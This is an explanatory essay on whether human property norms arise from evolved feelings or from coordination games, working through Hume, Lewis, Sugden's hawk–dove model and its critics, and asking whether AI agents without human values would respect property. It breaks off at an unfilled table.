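# Do human moral and property norms come from innate values or from coordination games, and would AIs respect property without human values?

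## The question and the ideas it depends on

Property norms are rules about who may use a thing, who may take it and who must leave it alone. There are two main explanations of why people follow them. The first is that natural selection gave humans motives and feelings about ownership, and the rules grow out of those. The second is that the rules are a stable solution to a problem that any agents would face if they wanted the same things and had to live near each other, whatever they felt. Many researchers accept some mixture of the two.

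Suppose someone leaves an unlocked bicycle outside a shop. Fifty people walk past while the owner is inside, and nobody takes it, though several of them would like a better bicycle. Perhaps they see it as someone else's and would feel guilty riding off on it, without working out any consequences. Or perhaps incentives stop them. A thief might run into the owner, a witness who talks, or the police, and anyone who owns a bicycle has something to lose in a town where people take bicycles. The incentive explanation doesn't require anyone to like the owner. On most days both explanations predict that the bicycle stays where it is. Their predictions differ when someone could take it safely and profitably, and knows it.

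The answer matters for artificial intelligence because AIs may not share human feelings. An agent with completely alien goals might follow a rule sustained by incentives, as long as those incentives apply to it, but might not follow a rule that depends on human feelings. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that property is mostly a matter of incentives and that AIs should therefore own property.

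### Norms, possession and property

A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group mostly follow and expect one another to follow, and they hold it against anyone who breaks it. Regular behaviour alone does not make a norm. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that most people brush their teeth in the morning, but nobody's brushing depends on whether the neighbours brush. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm requires people to expect both that others will behave a certain way and that others think one ought to. Someone who leaves someone else's bicycle alone because of a norm expects that others generally do the same and that they would think badly of her if she did not.

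Possession means physically holding or occupying a thing. Property is a claim that others recognise even when the owner is not holding the thing. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought that possession came first. *The Evolution of Property Rights* (Krier, 2008) retells his account, in which a person who took something from the common stock at first had a right to it only while possessing it. More durable rights came later, in food, clothing and shelter, and then in land, once population growth made fresh land scarce and people had to farm. Blackstone argued that no one would till a field if someone else could watch for a chance to seize the crop. The bicycle outside the shop is property in this fuller sense, because others recognise the owner's claim to it while the owner is indoors. A rule that protected only possession would let anyone ride it away.

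### Coordination games and conventions

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much each party wants each outcome. They can stand for money, safety, surviving offspring or anything else, and the parties don't have to be selfish or human.

The simplest case here has two drivers approaching each other on a road. Each can keep to the left or to the right, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The American philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 book *Convention* around this game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) also illustrates it with drivers. In each cell, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

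| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and so is both keeping right. A coordination game is a situation like this, with several possible equilibria, in which each party does best by matching what the others expect. Two drivers who each tossed a coin to choose a side would fail to match half the time and average 0.5 each, so they have good reason to want a settled rule, whether it is left or right.

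A convention is one of several possible equilibria, and it lasts because each person expects the others to follow it. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Lewis's stricter definition, under which everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes. Everyone also wants universal conformity as long as nearly everyone conforms, and would have wanted the same for some alternative rule if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. All of these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on.

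A convention can arise without anyone proposing it or agreeing to it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, on whom Lewis drew, gave the example of two men in a boat who come to row in time without promising each other to do so. This made the idea attractive to people trying to explain language, money and property, none of which seems to have begun with an explicit agreement.

Coordination can involve some conflict. Suppose a telephone call drops, and the caller who rings back pays for it. If one rings and the other waits, the one who waits gets 2 and the one who rings gets 1. If both ring or both wait, they can't talk and both get 0. Each would prefer the other to ring, but would rather pay than not talk. Property rules involve a similar conflict, because any rule that settles who keeps the bicycle suits one party better than the other. The economist Robert Sugden goes further and models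 property with the hawk–dove game, in which two rivals for one resource can each fight or give way. This game falls outside Lewis's definition because each party would always prefer the other to give way, but the broader sense of "convention" given above covers it.

When several equilibria would work, people can settle on one because it stands out to everyone. Such a solution is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the American economist Thomas Schelling. He asked his students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. Any other time and place would have worked as well if both had picked it. Schelling told *Region Focus* (2005) that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without any communication.

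Which option stands out as a focal point depends on the people choosing. In Marginal Revolution's *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* (2005), the blogger wrote that he had not been in the station for a good twenty years, that trains mattered less than they used to, and that he usually arrived at Penn Station when he did take one. The payoffs of the meeting game had not changed, but shared habits had, so two strangers with different habits might miss each other even though both wanted to meet.

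### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

In a coordination game, a person who expects the others to keep the rule has every reason to keep it too. The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher game. It takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices, but the version with money in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* is easier to follow. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and they receive these sums in euros:

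| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 euros by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way. The same holds for the other player, so both defect and get 1 euro each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Trust does not help, since a player who is sure the other will cooperate gains more from defecting (2 euros) than one who is sure the other will defect (1 euro).

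Hume described a prisoner's dilemma two centuries before the game was named. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would profit from the other's help, but neither has any fondness for the other. The farmer asked to help today expects nothing back tomorrow, so he stays at home, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security" (quoted in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two neighbours with unlocked bicycles could be in the same position, if each would gain by taking the other's bicycle whatever the other did and both would be better off without theft.

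Cooperation can become the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round the two players have a chance *p* of playing another, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, and that the other player cooperates until you defect once, then defects forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, or 3/(1 − *p*). If you always defect, you get 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever *p* is one half or more. For example, when *p* is 0.2, the expected total is 3.75 for cooperating and 5.25 for defecting, and when *p* is 0.9, the totals are 30 and 14.

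The calculation works without goodwill, but only if the players are likely to meet again, each can tell what the other did and punish the other for defecting, and nobody knows which round is the last. In a game of exactly a hundred rounds, the players have no future to protect in round 100, so both defect. That means they have nothing to protect in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in long games of known length, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, which suggests that they have less foresight, and less certainty about the other player's foresight, than the argument assumes.

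Cooperation is still only one possibility. If the other player is going to defect in every round regardless, you can do no better than to defect as well. The expected totals over the whole game, with *p* at 0.9 and so ten rounds on average, look like this:

| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate until betrayed | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| You always defect | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

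Now there are two equilibria, one much better for both players than the other, and each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. Repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Allowing more strategies adds many more equilibria. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any level of cooperation, including none. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game. The winner was "tit for tat", a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again against a field of sixty-three whose designers had all seen the first results. Those wins made reciprocity famous, but tit for tat is still one equilibrium among many, and a group that has settled into mutual theft may have no easy way out.

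### Why a feeling evolved and what moves a person now

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation for a behaviour. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) define ultimate explanations as explaining why a behaviour exists and proximate explanations as explaining how it works, and they argue that understanding behaviour requires both. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because biologists sometimes use it to mean a cause in the distant past and sometimes an adaptive function. "Evolutionary cause" and "present motive" are plainer terms and are sufficient here.

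Sugar is the standard example. Sweet food was scarce and valuable for most of human history, so natural selection favoured people who liked it. A person today eats cake because she likes it, not to leave more descendants, and she still likes it when sugar is so plentiful that eating it harms her.

Social feelings may work the same way. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips the waiter in a foreign restaurant she will never visit again. The law does not require the tip, the waiter cannot repay it and nobody she knows is watching. One explanation is that ancestral humans lived in small groups, where nearly every encounter was a round of a repeated game. Cheating someone you would meet again did you more harm than being needlessly decent to someone you would not, so selection could have favoured people who simply felt like being decent. On this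 account, the feeling exists because of the repeated game, but it still drives behaviour in situations where decency brings no return.

The historical part of that story is in dispute. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) reports the critics' reply that ancestral foragers probably did deal with strangers, through trade and feuds, and that people today can tell the difference, since they cooperate less when they are anonymous or when an interaction is about to end. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges the theory with simulations. Cooperative strategies spread under repeated play but never lasted once mutation could produce players who gave more than they received from stingy partners and less than they received from generous ones. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Competition between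 groups did not reliably sustain cooperation by itself either, but combining it with repeated play did. The resulting mixture of generosity inside the group and wariness outside it matched how people played in an experiment in Papua New Guinea. An equilibrium that looks stable in theory can therefore be fragile in an evolving population, and repeated play alone may not explain how humans got their social feelings. The distinction between evolutionary cause and present motive holds whichever history is right.

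People's present motives for following a norm differ in a similar way. Some people follow it to gain a reward or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and they stop complying if both the reward and the threat disappear. Others have internalised the norm and follow it because breaking it feels wrong, even when breaking it would benefit them. They may still break it sometimes. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a diner who feels that she ought to tip 20 per cent but stiffs the waiter anyway.

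An innate value is a motive or feeling that develops reliably in humans because of natural selection, without anyone having to teach it. People also internalise rules they had to learn, such as local rules about tipping, so an internalised norm need not be innate. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans have an inborn mechanism that picks up whatever norms surround them and attaches an intrinsic motive to each one. If something like that is right, a passer-by could feel real guilt at the thought of taking the bicycle even though nothing about bicycles or ownership was built into her. We therefore cannot use guilt alone to decide between the two explanations.

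### Three separate questions

Arguments about property often treat the following as one question:

- Where did property norms first come from?
- What keeps people following them today?
- Would agents with other kinds of minds arrive at them?

Krier contrasts two accounts of how property rights began. In one, people designed them together because they saw the benefit. In the other, individuals acting for themselves happened to converge on conventions, with no plan or authority. Either account could be true of the distant past without explaining why someone today leaves another person's bicycle alone, because a norm may persist for different reasons than those that started it. For example, guilt and policing may now sustain a norm that began as a bare convention, while one that began in instinct may now survive because courts enforce it.

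Lewis described one way a convention can become a norm. Once people follow a convention, each person can see that the others expect her to conform and want her to, so they will tend to reproach or distrust her if she does not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could in principle follow a convention indefinitely without regarding it as a norm or trying to punish those who broke it.

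Gilbert's agents are relevant to the question about other minds because they would leave the bicycle where it was and feel nothing about it. But the answer for other minds does not follow directly from the human case. If human property norms began in feeling, agents without that feeling might still reach similar rules by calculation. If the norms began as the solution to a game, other agents might not be playing that game. They might not expect to meet the same partners again, might have little to fear from retaliation, or might find different solutions obvious. The answer also depends on what "arrive at" means. Agents could work out property rules among themselves and apply them only to each other, or they could join a society that already has such rules and find it in their interest to follow them.

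## The view that property is a convention

On this view, respect for ownership can arise without being innate or ordered by a ruler. People who want the same scarce things and can hurt each other gain from having some rule about who gives way. Once most of them follow the same rule, each does best by following it too.

The view has two older rivals. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, thought that the state creates property: "Property and law are born together, and die together." John Locke thought that property came before the state, because someone who mixes his labour with an unowned thing makes it his. Crawford (2022), in *Property as Emergent Order*, argues against both. A woman who leaves her coat on a cinema seat while she visits the snack bar has no legal right to the seat, but other people leave it alone, so law cannot be the only source of such rules. Locke has to explain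 why one person's digging should bind everyone else without their agreement, and why it should earn him the field rather than just wages or nothing at all.

### Hume on honesty

Hume set out the convention view in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). By "justice" he mainly meant respecting property and keeping promises, and he thought it an artificial virtue, unlike a parent's care for a child. His argument in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* starts from the idea that people who praise an action are really praising its motive. The motive that first makes an action good can't be the wish to do a good action, because that would be circular. A parent who looks after a child has another motive, affection.

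Hume asks why a man who has borrowed money should return it. Self-interest alone is a reason to keep it. Concern for the public can't be the motive, because the loan may be secret and people who pay their debts seldom think of the public. Kindness to the lender gives him no reason if the lender is an enemy, or a miser with no use for the money. Hume finds no natural motive that covers all these cases, and concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions. He didn't think this made justice fake. "Tho' the rules of justice be artificial, they are not arbitrary," he wrote, and he thought they could be called laws of nature, since humans are an inventive species and this invention is obvious and necessary.

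In the next part of the book, *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume describes the problem that the invention solves. A thief cannot take someone's peace of mind, and gains nothing by damaging someone's body. But possessions can be taken without losing their value, and there are not enough of them to go round. Hume thought that in nearly everyone the kind feelings, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. But those feelings go first to family and friends, so a devoted father may have as much reason to grab things as an egoist does. Goodwill towards strangers is too weak to stop him. Only the love of gain is strong enough to restrain itself, and it does so once people see that they end up with more if they leave other people's things alone, provided the others do the same.

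Hume used his example of the two rowers to show how this could happen without a contract. He thought the rule about possessions developed slowly, as people experienced the trouble caused by breaking it. On this account, property would have no point if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for others as much as for themselves. Hume observed that people don't divide up the air and that close friends tend to share their goods. He later argued in *Of Justice* that public usefulness is the sole origin of justice, and concluded that the rules of justice would not bind people in their dealings with creatures too weak to resist.

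Property is harder to sustain by convention than rowing a boat together. A rower who stops gets nowhere and his partner notices at once, but someone who steals when nobody is looking keeps what he took, and the general practice of honesty continues. Hume saw that a single honest act can leave a person poorer and even the public worse off, as when a good man returns a great fortune to a miser. The benefit comes from the whole system, without which he thought society would dissolve. That is a good reason to want the system, but a weaker reason to be honest every time. People therefore need some further reason for honesty, such as the risk of a fight, a reputation to protect, or moral feelings that grow up around the rule.

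### How people settle who owns what

A general agreement to respect possessions is useless until people know what belongs to whom. Hume argues in *Of the rules, which determine property* against giving each thing to whoever can make the best use of it, because several people may be equally suited to a thing and everyone is biased in their own case, so the quarrels would start again. He acknowledges in *Of the transference of property by consent* that the rules that do work depend a good deal on chance and often leave people with things that don't suit them.

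When a society first forms, the simplest rule is that everyone keeps what they have, because people hate to part with things they have long used but can easily live without things they never had. But Hume noticed that this rule can't last, because a thief would own whatever he got away with. People later assign a thing to whoever had it first or, if nobody can trace that, to whoever has had it for a very long time. The owner of a garden also owns its fruit. Children inherit, partly because the parent would presumably have wanted it and partly because people work harder and save more if their families will benefit.

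Hume also explains inheritance by mental association, since when a man dies, his children are the people who come to mind. He suspected that such associations, more than usefulness, fixed most of the rules of property. In his example, a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over a bottle of Rhenish, a bottle of Burgundy and a bottle of port, and an umpire gives each man the wine of his own country (though port is actually Portuguese). Nobody is better off than under some other division, but this one seems to fit. Similarly, a hunter who has chased a hare to exhaustion would feel wronged if a stranger rushed in and took it, but a man reaching for an apple has no complaint if someone quicker picks it.

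*Hume's Counterpoint* (Schlicht 1995) points out that these are two separate arguments. Usefulness explains why there is a rule about ownership, and imagination explains which rule people choose. The second argument resembles Schelling's idea of focal points, which came two centuries later. It also makes the theory depend partly on human psychology. Agents who found a rule useful might still associate owners with things differently, and so might settle on different owners.

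### From Lewis to Sugden

Lewis made Hume's idea precise. His definition, given above, explains why a convention lasts without an agreement. He also explained how a convention starts, through precedent. Once people have solved a problem one way, even by luck, that solution stands out the next time, and each new success gives them more reason to expect the same again.

Sugden's book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, first published in 1986, extends the idea to disputes over property, which Lewis's definition leaves out. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, asks whether self-enforcing property rules could develop without a legal system among people who care only about their own interests. To answer this, he borrowed the hawk–dove game from biology and made two changes, which Krier describes. Payoffs represent whatever people want rather than surviving offspring, and successful behaviour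 spreads because people learn and imitate it instead of inheriting it.

### The hawk–dove game, step by step

*Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) credits the ownership version of the game to the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker, who published it in 1976. Two rivals of equal strength meet over a resource worth 4. A hawk fights until one of them is hurt, and an injury costs 10. A dove backs off from a hawk. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 and an even chance of losing 10, so each expects (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves share the resource and get 2 each. Your payoffs are therefore:

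| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| You fight | −3 | 4 |
| You yield | 0 | 2 |

Neither choice is always the better one. It is better to fight someone who will yield (4 against 2) and to yield to someone who will fight (0 against −3), because the worst result is a serious injury, not the loss of the resource. Crawford stresses that this differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where people who meet only once need some outside penalty to keep them from defecting. He thinks the game describes real disputes because, as Thomas Hobbes observed, even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with the help of friends, so a robber usually has something to fear from his victim.

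Suppose first that nobody pays attention to who owns what, and that a share *p* of the population are hawks. The average payoffs are:

- hawk: −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*
- dove: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

The two average payoffs are equal when 4 − 7*p* = 2 − 2*p*, so *p* = 0.4. If hawks make up half the population, they average 0.5 and doves average 1, so hawks decline. If they make up 30 per cent, they average 1.9 and doves 1.4, so hawks increase. The population settles at 40 per cent hawks, and everyone averages 1.2. If nobody fought, everyone would average 2. The difference is 0.8 because two hawks meet in 16 per cent of encounters (0.4 × 0.4), and each fight lowers each participant's payoff by 5 on average. A population of only doves would not last, because a lone hawk among them would get 4 every time.

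Now suppose that one of the two got there first, that both can see which one it was, and that everyone is the owner in half of their encounters. Maynard Smith used the name "bourgeois" for the strategy of fighting as owner and yielding as intruder. When everyone follows it, there are no fights. Each gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2. A newcomer who behaves differently in this population does worse:

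| Newcomer's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always yield (dove) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fight (hawk) | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Yield as owner, fight as intruder | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

The hawk does as well as anyone when he is the owner, but as an intruder he keeps meeting owners who fight back. The dove avoids injury but shares things she could have kept. Biologists call behaviour like the bourgeois rule an evolutionarily stable strategy, because no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. The rule can be stable even if nobody in the population values ownership or has a word for it.

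The result depends on the harm from injury being greater than the value of the resource. If the injury stays at 10 but the resource is worth 12, two hawks average 1 each, which is better than the 0 that a dove gets against a hawk. A hawk who meets a dove gets 12, instead of the 6 he would get by sharing. Fighting is then the better choice whatever the other does, although both would do better if they shared. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the ownership rule collapses. Crawford replies that this is not a fault in the theory, since no punishment, however severe, would persuade a starving man not to steal.

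### The mirror-image rule

The last strategy in the table, yielding as owner and fighting as intruder, does badly only because everyone else is bourgeois. If everyone followed it, whoever arrived second would take the thing, and there would still be no fights. Each person would get 0 as owner and 4 as intruder, for the same average of 2. A dove in this population would average 1, a hawk 0.5 and someone who follows the bourgeois rule −0.5. These are the same numbers as before with the roles exchanged, so this rule is as stable as the bourgeois one.

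Either rule could also spread through a population that has no rule. A few bourgeois newcomers among 40 per cent hawks and 60 per cent doves would average 1.2 against them, the same as the hawks and doves themselves. But two bourgeois players who met would average 2, while a hawk meeting a bourgeois player averages 0.5 and a dove averages 1, so the newcomers' numbers would grow. The same is true of a few followers of the mirror-image rule, so which rule spreads depends on which happens to appear first.

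Respect for owners is therefore a convention in the sense used here, because another rule would have done the same job. This supports Hume and Lewis, but it also leaves them with a problem, because the model gives no reason why possession should nearly always win. In many animal species the resident normally wins a dispute over territory, and no known human society follows the rule that newcomers take everything. Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons discuss this mismatch between theory and nature in their review *The evolution of respect for property* (2015).

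Owners may have a small advantage in a fight, perhaps because they know the ground. Suppose they win 60 per cent of fights. In the population without rules, an owner now averages 1.76 by fighting and 1.2 by yielding, while an intruder averages 0.64 by fighting and 1.2 by yielding. Owners will therefore tend to fight and intruders to yield, which leads towards the bourgeois rule. The same advantage would not overturn an established version of the opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders. An owner who resisted would expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, compared with 0 for yielding, and would have to win more than five fights in seven to do better by resisting. A small advantage can therefore explain how a population came to respect owners. Krier adds that possession could begin as a sign of strength and continue to settle disputes after it no longer indicates who is stronger.

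The simple game also treats every encounter as separate. Under the mirror-image rule, a winner becomes an owner and has to give the thing up to the next arrival. Krier says animals following this rule would be forever moving from one territory to another, with no time to breed. He cites a possible solution from Hanna Kokko and colleagues (2006), whose models let a territory's value depend on how the rest of the population behaves instead of fixing it in advance. A territory is worth little if someone is about to take it. The same reasoning applies to Blackstone's farmer, but much less to a piece of fruit, which the winner can eat on the spot. Waste alone doesn't end the mirror-image rule, because the first owner to resist would still face intruders who expected to win.

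Krier also reports Sugden's explanation of why humans favour possession, which is that it stands out. Anyone can see who is holding a thing, and holding is hard to fake. A rule that favoured the needier or more generous person would require fine judgements on which the two parties would disagree. Possession also suggests that the holder has done some work to get the thing, and people tend to think such work deserves a reward. Sugden thought it would be unsurprising if humans had an inborn sense of territory too, since so many animals do. This is quite a concession, because it means that the game explains why there is a stable rule, but something about human minds helps to explain which rule people settle on.

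The same reasoning can apply where nobody possesses the thing in dispute. Sugden (2005), in *Possession*, gives the example of the oil and gas under the North Sea. No state occupied the seabed, and most of the possible claimants could do each other considerable harm. The Geneva Convention of 1958 had supplied a default boundary for such cases, a line equidistant from the two coasts, regardless of which country needed the oil most. Closeness to the shore played the role that possession plays on land.

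### How a regularity comes to carry resentment

The theory so far explains why a calculating person leaves the bicycle alone, but not why the owner is furious and feels wronged when somebody takes it. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) argues that a rule is likely to gain moral force when nearly everyone follows it and each follower benefits if the people he deals with follow it too. In the game, an owner who stands firm gets 4 from an intruder who respects the rule and −3 from one who does not, so a grab leaves her 7 worse off than she had every reason to expect. Other people are sometimes owners too, so they have reason to take her side. An owner who gives way when he could have kept the thing also breaks the rule, but this harms nobody, and people don't resent such generosity.

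Hume thought instead that people invented the rules of property but care about them because of natural sympathy. In a small group, he argued, people keep the rules because they can see that breaking them damages an arrangement they need. In a large society they easily lose sight of this in their own conduct, but they still notice when someone cheats them, and they sympathise with other victims. Eventually they judge themselves in the same way. Hume added that parents help by teaching honesty early, and that a person's reputation depends most on how he treats other people's property. He accepted that politicians also encourage these feelings, but insisted that they could not have created them from nothing.

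On Sugden's account, moral feeling should attach to whichever rule a group happens to follow. People raised under the opposite rule would be indignant at an owner who refused to hand over his house to a newcomer. Nobody has found such a society, but there is some laboratory evidence. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, people played a hawk–dove game in which the researchers varied how a player came to possess the disputed asset. Possession led players to coordinate only on the bourgeois rule, never on its opposite, and they coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset. This fits Sugden's remark about work. But the subjects had lived with ownership all their lives, so the result can't show whether they were following an instinct or a habit.

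Wilson (2013), in *Further towards a theory of the emergence of property*, argues from laboratory experiments that rules of property grow out of what people already know to be morally right, and that their immediate purpose is to protect people from losing things through wrongful harm. If so, the sequence is reversed, and the regularity follows from moral judgement. His experiments have the same limitation, since adults who set up a new property rule in a laboratory already know many others they could copy.

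### Property by design or by accident

Krier's contrast between designed property and unplanned conventions is mainly a criticism of the economist Harold Demsetz. In an influential 1967 article, Demsetz argued that property rights appear when they become worth the trouble of setting up. His example was a people on Canada's Labrador Peninsula who had hunted beaver on land open to all of them. When European traders began buying furs in the early 1700s, hunting increased, beaver grew scarce, and the group divided the land into family territories.

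Krier objects that this explains why people would want property but not how they would get it. To set up a system together, they would have to cooperate, and their failure to cooperate over the beaver was the original problem. A convention can form without a meeting or a vote. He compares the theory that people designed property to intelligent design, and the theory that it arose by convention to Darwinian evolution. He also thinks the first property rules must have been conventions, because early humans used tools for millions of years before they could have planned a legal system. He infers this from what early humans were capable of, and there is no direct record of their rules.

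The two theories also disagree about what happens when things become more valuable. Demsetz holds that rising value creates property, whereas in the hawk–dove game it destroys the rule, as the change from 4 to 12 showed. Krier concludes that conventions need a fair degree of abundance, and he notes Hume's similar claim that a society can manage without government while its members own few things of little value.

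Conventions also have to be simple. A rule that protects only what people are holding is the easiest to explain, but Krier thinks the same process can produce broader rules. A ploughed and planted field shows that someone has a claim to it even when he has gone home. On the Yorkshire coast, according to Sugden, people who gathered driftwood left it in a pile with two stones on top, and others respected the pile. Once people respect such signs, owners can exclude others, use the thing as they like, and pass it on. But Krier finds it inconceivable that the fine distinctions of modern property law, with its future interests and many kinds of restriction, came about in this way. He attributes those to governments, which appeared only in the last ten thousand years or so.

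### Hodgson's objection

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson thinks that the theory explains possession at most, not property. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, defines possession as control of a thing and property as a right to it that a legitimate legal authority recognises. A bird on its territory and a bandit with a stolen horse both have possession but no right. Hodgson accepts that models of the hawk–dove kind may explain possessive instincts, and that norms of possession can hold where the state is weak or absent, as he grants it was for most of human history. But he holds that only a state, with judges and lawmakers, can turn possession into property.

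Hodgson argues that the disagreement is about more than words, for two main reasons. First, a theory built on self-interest leaves out that people also obey the law because they think it right or accept the authority behind it. Second, legal property lets people do things that possession alone does not. The owner of a registered house can borrow against it, which merely living there would not allow, because the lender can check who owns it and a court will enforce the loan. Hodgson adds that laboratory experiments in which people develop their own property rules rely on trust and reputation, which work much less well in a large society than in a small group.

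Defenders of the convention view can reply that people can have a recognised claim to something without controlling it or holding legal title to it. The woman at the snack bar isn't controlling her seat, and no court would give it to her, but other people recognise her claim. Whalers and gold miners managed larger claims beyond the reach of courts. *A Defense of Humean Property Theory* (Lindsay 2021) describes how such recognition could grow. Two neighbours stop taking each other's things, at first only to avoid a fight. After a while each risks leaving something unguarded, finds it still there, and does so more often. Others see the advantage and copy them. By the definition of property used here, these neighbours have property before they have a state. Hodgson accepts that such theories explain customary rights to some extent, but he won't call those rights "property".

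Lindsay also replies, following Hume, that political authority is itself a convention. People obey a court partly because they expect others to obey it. No government could watch everyone all the time, and the threat of punishment works only because most people keep the rules without it, which leaves few enough offenders to catch. This answers Hodgson's claim that authority has to come from outside the convention. His point about mortgages and land registers still stands, because a distant bank cannot learn who owns a house from an expectation shared by neighbours. And even if courts depend on shared expectations once they exist, somebody had to set up the first ones, and Krier admits that the convention theory does not explain how.

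## The view that respect for property is part of human nature

Nativists about property think that its rules grew out of feelings that natural selection gave humans. They claim that these feelings develop in nearly everyone, and that people would resent losing what they hold even in a society whose rules gave it to whoever arrived next. They don't have to claim that children are born knowing the rules, or that upbringing makes no difference. If nativists are right, they can also explain why the rules nearly always favor the possessor, which the hawk–dove game doesn't explain.

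### Stake's property "instinct"

In "The Property 'Instinct'" (2004), the American law professor Jeffrey Stake argues that animals need food, shelter and territory to survive, so one would expect selection to produce an urge to get and keep them. He also makes the bolder claim that selection shaped some fairly specific rules about who should have what. The law often favours whoever had a thing first and whoever has it now. Stake traces both preferences to evolutionarily stable strategies among human ancestors, such as the bourgeois rule, and thinks that lawyers much later turned the feelings behind them into doctrine.

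Stake treats inheritance similarly. Most people leave their property to close relatives, and when someone dies without a will the law usually does the same. Relatives share genes, so a parent who provides for his children helps his own genes to survive. Stake also explains adverse possession, the rule that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough becomes its owner. On his account, the occupier is by then attached to the land and would suffer more from losing it than the absent owner would gain from getting it back.

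These parallels are suggestive, but usefulness could explain most of them too. A rule that favours possessors is easy to apply, and adverse possession settles old doubts about ownership. First possession is also a poor guide to who ends up with things. *The continuing evolution of ownership* points out that among humans the first possessor usually passes an item on to the group, to someone of higher status or to the holder of a legal title. Stake's argument also does not explain how selection would make an owner care more about a thing than a rival who needs it just as much does.

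### Why selection might make owners care more

Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, try to explain with a model how respect for property could have evolved. In the model, some people, chosen at random, get an opportunity to hunt. Each of them decides how hard to hunt and catches a hare. Each of the others then looks for a hunter and tries to take some of the catch. If there are no hunters left to challenge, he has to live on poor food, such as roots.

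When a hunter and an interloper meet, they choose simultaneously how much effort to put into contesting the hare, then divide it in proportion to their efforts. If the hunter puts in 3 units and the interloper 1, the hunter keeps three quarters. Each person's biological fitness is the logarithm of what he eats, minus his total effort. Because of the logarithm, an extra mouthful adds much more to a starving man's fitness than to a well-fed man's.

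People in the model act on feelings rather than aiming at fitness, and a number *v* represents how much someone cares about eating the hare. If *v* is 1, he cares as much as the hare is worth to his fitness. Everyone inherits two such numbers, *v*₁ for when he is the hunter and *v*₂ for when he is the interloper. Each contestant adds effort until he feels that any more would not be worth it, which makes the ratio of the hunter's effort to the interloper's equal to √(*v*₁/*v*₂). A hunter who cared four times as much as his rival would put in twice the effort and keep two thirds of the hare.

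If the contest were all that mattered, selection would set the numbers for both roles at two thirds rather than 1. This is because each contestant can see how keen the other is, and the harder one pushes, the more the other gains by pushing back. Two people who both cared at 1 would each put in 0.5 of effort and divide the hare equally. Someone slightly less keen would lose a little meat but save more in effort, partly because his rival would relax in response.

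But the hunter's valuation, *v*₁, also determines how hard he hunts, and a man who didn't care much about hares would rarely catch one. Selection therefore keeps *v*₁ closer to 1 than the interloper's valuation, *v*₂, which affects only the contest. In a second version of the model, nobody has worked for the food, but the person holding it can defend it more easily, hide it, or eat some. Selection again raises the holder's valuation, because his effort is more productive, and lowers the interloper's.

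The equations give these results for three cases. In the second, each unit of the holder's effort counts as four. In the third, every hunter faces a challenger, and doubling the hunting effort raises the catch by about 41 per cent.

| | Holder's *v* | Rival's *v* | Holder's effort | Rival's effort | Holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
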